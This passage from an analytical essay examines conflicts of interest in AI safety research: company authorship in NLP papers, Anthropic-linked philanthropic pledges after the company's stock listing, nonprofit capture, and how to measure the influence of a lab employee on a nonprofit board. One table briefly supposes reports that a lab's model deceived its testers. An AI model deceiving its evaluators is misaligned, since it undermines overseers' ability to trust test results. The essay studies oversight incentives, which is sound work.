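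*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) counts company authors in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Bosten and Kleinberg downloaded papers from the field's main conferences, workshops and journals, and sorted authors' affiliations by searching for company names and words such as "University" or "GmbH". Of 58,687 papers, 16,226 (27.65%) had at least one author at a company. The share stayed below a quarter between 2002 and 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still more than a third in 2024. The share was 35% at EMNLP, one of the top conferences, and 18% at workshops.

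Bosten and Kleinberg treat any company affiliation as a conflict of interest, whatever the paper is about. A Google employee's paper on Finnish grammar would count, though Google has little at stake in it, while a paper by a professor who owned Google shares would not. They did not examine what the papers concluded, and they wrote that a conflict is not necessarily a problem. Because the association that publishes the papers does not require authors to state their conflicts, Bosten and Kleinberg suggested adding a statement or checkbox to the submission form.

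In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research from five companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with research from six leading American universities. They collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, which produces text or images. With help from an OpenAI model, they picked out 1,178 papers on safety or reliability and sorted them by subject. Company researchers concentrated on testing and on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as intended. Research on bias and ethics was far more prominent at the universities.

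Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for risks that appear once the public uses a model, such as misinformation, bad medical advice and manipulation. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities' mentioned any of them. The gap comes mostly from medicine and misinformation. Misinformation appeared in 0.5% of company papers and 1.5% of university papers.

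The companies did not lag on other awkward subjects. Papers on persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour made up about 0.4% of each group's output (only six papers at the companies), and so did papers on disclosure and auditing. Papers on false answers and coding errors made up twice as large a share at the companies (1.6% against 0.8%), perhaps because customers complain about such faults. These numbers are small, but they do not suggest that companies simply avoid whatever embarrasses them.

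There are other reasons so few people study these risks. Companies hold the records of how people use their models, so university researchers often cannot get the data. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about studies that involve human subjects. The main obstacles were a lack of time, money and participants. Companies have also become more secretive, so counts of published papers may miss some of their research on these risks.

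Strauss and colleagues blame the companies' priorities partly on commercial incentives and partly on the belief that AI threatens human existence, which directs attention to the model rather than to the product people use. Many safety nonprofits hold the same belief, so one with no ties to any lab could choose much the same subjects as Anthropic does. Researchers therefore could not determine from a comparison of topics whether a nonprofit's choices reflect its convictions or industry capture.

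The third paper, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), gives an example of poor disclosure. In 2024 seventeen researchers published an article arguing that governments should demand strong evidence of risk before committing to far-reaching AI policies. The paper found that five of the seventeen had company positions that the article did not mention. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and World Labs. That October the article gained a note that several authors had "unlisted affiliations", but the note did not name them.

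A policymaker would have wanted those names, because the companies might face the regulation under discussion. But Casper and colleagues could not show that the ties affected the argument, and twelve people without such undisclosed positions signed it too. Casper and colleagues also compared a recent letter opposing an AI bill with old statements from the debates on smoking and climate change, and asked readers to guess which was which. The wording is strikingly similar, but that does not show that the AI letter was wrong, because people who ask for more evidence are sometimes right.

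### How much safety funding depends on Anthropic

Donors can tie a nonprofit to a lab even when nobody from the lab sits on its board. The most important donor here is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has said it holds a large share of the philanthropic money in AI safety.

Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes that admission from a post in which Coefficient Giving asked other funders to join the field and correct its blind spots. Transformer, a news site about AI, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

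Most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from Facebook shares rather than AI shares. Its founders are Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient Giving. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the couple's fortune had supplied most of the $7 billion given away so far.

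Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson said that in 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). They did not disclose which nonprofit, so outsiders cannot tell whether those shares will pay for AI safety grants or how much of the field's future funding depends on them.

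Anthropic's founders and staff may soon give far more. The table uses figures from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), collected after Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026.

| Source | Approximate value | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders' pledges | $112 billion at the listing price of $83 a share | 80% of their shares; not legally binding |
| Employees' pledges | $23 billion | About half the staff take part |
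| Anthropic's match for employees' pledges | $53 billion at $95 a share | One to three shares for each share pledged |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | 5% of the company; no timetable for spending it |

Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Many of these donors care about global health or animal welfare, and the founders have not chosen recipients. But safety nonprofits are small, so even a small share would change the field. One per cent of the founders' pledges would be about 30 times the $36.6 million that Coefficient Giving granted Redwood Research in November 2025.

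The last two rows of the table show company money. The Public Benefit Fund belongs entirely to Anthropic. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company might make large donations to traditional nonprofits from it but would not use the fund's shares for lobbying. The company's match of employee gifts is harder to classify, because a nonprofit that takes gifts from lab staff but not from labs would have to decide whether it could keep the three shares the company adds to each one the employee gives.

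### What the stock market listing changes

The listing turns pledges into spendable money, though not at once. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders face restrictions for up to a year. Some gifts will then go into donor-advised funds, which let donors recommend grants whenever they like, so charities may wait longer.

In March 2026 Transformer valued the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion. According to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, they were worth almost $80 billion by late October, and the listing price raised that to $112 billion. Prices can fall as quickly. Within days of the listing, the other three sources in the table had lost about $12 billion in value, more than Coefficient Giving has ever given away.

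TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) concludes that the budget for checking AI labs will rise and fall with the labs' share prices, and might shrink just when checks are most needed. That would be a serious problem if an accident caused share prices to fall. This is a forecast for now, since Coefficient Giving still depends mainly on the Facebook fortune.

A listing can also weaken the tie. While Anthropic was private, donors who wanted to diversify had to wait for the share sales that the company occasionally arranged. Once the restrictions end, donors can sell whenever they like and invest the money elsewhere, and a charity can sell donated shares the day it receives them. A nonprofit with five years of income in government bonds has little reason to worry about Anthropic's share price, even if all the money came from Anthropic's staff.

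Anthropic's founders will keep much of their control over the company even if they give away most of their shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share, held by a company the founders own, that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally but no right to profits. A separate trust, whose members are meant to have no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board. A founder could therefore donate a fortune to the nonprofits that examine Anthropic while still helping to run the company.

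### Whether donors can compromise evaluators

Critics of Anthropic-linked money argue partly that grateful nonprofits will go easy on the company. Transformer quotes a prediction from an online forum that donors in the industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". It also quotes Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. Elmore has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. But Coefficient Giving may simply think the campaign is a poor use of money, and Elmore, whose group was turned down, is not a neutral witness.

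Even so, industrial selection could easily happen in AI safety. Holden Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, has written that its employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of nonprofits that might review the company. If those employees sincerely prefer groups that work with labs, those groups will grow while campaigning groups do not, even though no grantee has changed its views.

Offending a donor is probably a bigger danger to a nonprofit than a fall in the share price. Suppose a nonprofit receives $10 million a year from people who hold Anthropic shares, and one of its reports lowers the share price by 1%. If gifts fell in proportion, the nonprofit would lose $100,000. If the report offended one donor who gave $2 million, the nonprofit could lose 20 times as much.

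Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, denies that it acts for Anthropic. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith. He also argued that philanthropy has to pay for checks on AI because governments move slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. He said Redwood would not exist without it. This is a good reason to want philanthropic money, but it does not show which donors should provide it.

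Nonprofits can refuse the gifts or limit them. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it took no money from AI companies, their executives or people it worked with directly on major risk decisions. Its present policy is broader and bans gifts from any frontier lab employee. GiveWell (2017), which recommends charities, caps support from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures at 20% of its operating costs. With such a cap, a safety nonprofit could lose its largest donor and still pay most of its staff. However, the cap covers only GiveWell's own costs, and Coefficient Giving has separately committed $1 billion for GiveWell to direct to other charities.

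Many people in effective altruism learned the value of having several funders in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and promised grants disappeared. The head of one animal charity told Pollard that they now try not to rely too heavily on anyone. But a nonprofit whose 500 donors all work at Anthropic has only partly diversified its funding. If one donor becomes angry with the nonprofit, the other 499 may not share that anger, but the nonprofit is still exposed to a fall in Anthropic's shares and to any view of AI that most of the company's staff hold.

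Pooled funds have similarly mixed effects. Donors can give through Coefficient Giving and let its staff choose the grantees, so an Anthropic employee may never learn that their gift paid for a critical report, and the report's readers may not learn it either.

### Where the tobacco comparison holds

AI labs resemble tobacco and drug companies in ways that make research vulnerable. They hold data that outsiders need, they fund much of the field, and governments are deciding how strictly to regulate them. Casper and colleagues add that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the 2023 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

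But the tobacco companies all wanted people to believe that smoking was safe, so anyone looking for bias knew which direction to expect. AI labs' interests vary from one finding to another, as the table shows.

| What a nonprofit might report | Why a lab might welcome it | Why a lab might dislike it |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own model deceived its testers | The lab looks honest for allowing the test | Customers may lose trust |
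| A rival's model deceived its testers | Customers may switch | Governments may regulate every lab |
| AI is improving faster than expected | Investors expect growth | The public may demand a slowdown |
| The law should require outside audits | A rich lab can afford them more easily than a small rival | Audits cost money and may go badly |
| Labs should stop training larger models | The leading lab might keep its lead | The lab loses future products |

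Anthropic in particular markets itself on safety, and it told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that it wants AI companies to compete on safety. An Anthropic employee on a nonprofit's board might therefore welcome more research on dangerous models, especially other companies' models. Redwood's part in the Hugging Face investigation raises the same possibility, because the founders of Redwood's main funder had invested in Anthropic and the investigation concerned OpenAI, Anthropic's rival. Nothing suggests that the investment affected the findings, but if it had, it would have made them harsher on OpenAI.

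Some lab leaders also ask for regulation. Dario Amodei has outlined a law that would bind his own company, and Canelakes reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. But a lab could support rules that suit its own products, much as Philip Morris International funded a foundation to end smoking while it was bringing out a replacement for cigarettes. Still, a director who wants stricter laws than the nonprofit's staff do would not fit the usual picture of capture.

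Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list such dangers partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weaker evidence of candour than it seems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and played it down. He also read it as saying the company would slow down only if the whole industry did.

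Another difference is that many lab staff came from the safety field. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees did. They often shared the nonprofits' opinions before a lab paid them, so it is harder to attribute a nonprofit's agreement with an Anthropic director to the tie. Their shared history may also make the tie stronger, because it is easier to doubt a stranger from a tobacco company than an old colleague.

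Even if Anthropic has captured the AI safety field, some prominent members still criticize it publicly, despite old friendships. On the day the company listed, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September over safety. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and has since co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for labs, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

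The sponsorship effect in medicine is therefore a reason to expect some bias in AI research, but it can't be used to estimate the size of that bias. Cochrane's reviewers could usually tell whether a trial favoured the sponsor's drug, but it is much harder to tell whether a study favours an AI lab. For example, when Anthropic reports that criminals have used its model Claude to write malware, one reader may conclude that the product is dangerous, while another may conclude that the company is acting responsibly.

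The comparison with tobacco fits best where the labs' interests are most alike, as on a halt to training. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's business plan as depending on AI that helps build better AI. A law against using AI this way would hurt Anthropic's main competitors as well.

### How to measure the effect of a board seat

Researchers could compare what nonprofits published before and after a lab employee joined their boards, using legal filings to date the appointments. They would also need similar nonprofits that never appointed anyone from a lab for comparison, because the whole field changes over time.

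Suppose that 30% of a nonprofit's publications examined a named lab's conduct before the appointment and 20% did afterwards. If the share at the comparison nonprofits fell from 30% to 26% over the same years, the appointment could account for at most six of the ten percentage points.

Since the direction of any bias is uncertain, the researchers should count publications about the director's employer separately from those about its rivals. If the nonprofit became less critical only of the employer, that would suggest that one company had captured it. If it became less critical of every lab, the director might have persuaded colleagues that cooperation works better, or the nonprofit might have come to serve the whole industry. The researchers should also publish their predictions in advance, so that they could not call every change a sign of bias.

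Raters would have to judge how critical each publication was without knowing when it appeared or which nonprofit wrote it. Lesser and colleagues did something similar when they removed sponsors' names from articles on soft drinks. Researchers could replace the labs' names with letters, though a rater who follows the news would sometimes guess them. Researchers should also allow for the time it takes to write a paper, because work on one that comes out three months after an appointment probably began before it.

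The hardest problem is that nonprofits choose their directors. One that already wants to work more closely with labs may invite a lab employee for that reason, in which case its publications would have changed anyway. Researchers could check whether the change began before the appointment. Even better, they could compare these nonprofits with ones that wanted the tie just as much and offered a lab employee a seat, but could not appoint them, for instance because the lab refused permission. They could also look at what happens when directors leave. If a nonprofit wrote less about a lab while the lab's employee was on the board and more after the employee left, the seat would be a more likely cause.

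Researchers cannot tell from publications which studies were never begun. A few nonprofits could agree to record every project that staff propose, with the date and the board's decision, and deposit the list with a university. Researchers could then see whether, after a director from industry joined the board, staff proposed fewer studies of the director's employer, or proposed as many but had more of them rejected. The nonprofits would also have to record grants and donors, since an appointment and a gift may come at the same time.

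Too few AI safety nonprofits currently have lab employees on their boards for a good comparison of publications before and after an appointment. A study would need about 290 publications from each period to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 30% to 20% in the share with a given feature. A nonprofit that publishes 20 a year would need more than 14 years to produce each set. Pooling several nonprofits would shorten the wait, but the study would need more publications if it included a comparison group, and also because papers from the same organisation tend to resemble each other.

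Researchers could do a related study much sooner. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing what individual authors publish before and after they join a company, and they have released their data, including the papers' full text. The data cover tens of thousands of papers, so they should include many such authors. A job is a closer tie than a board seat, so if authors' conclusions stayed the same after they joined a company, a few board meetings a year would probably not change a director's opinions much either. But the study would not measure a director's power over other people's work.
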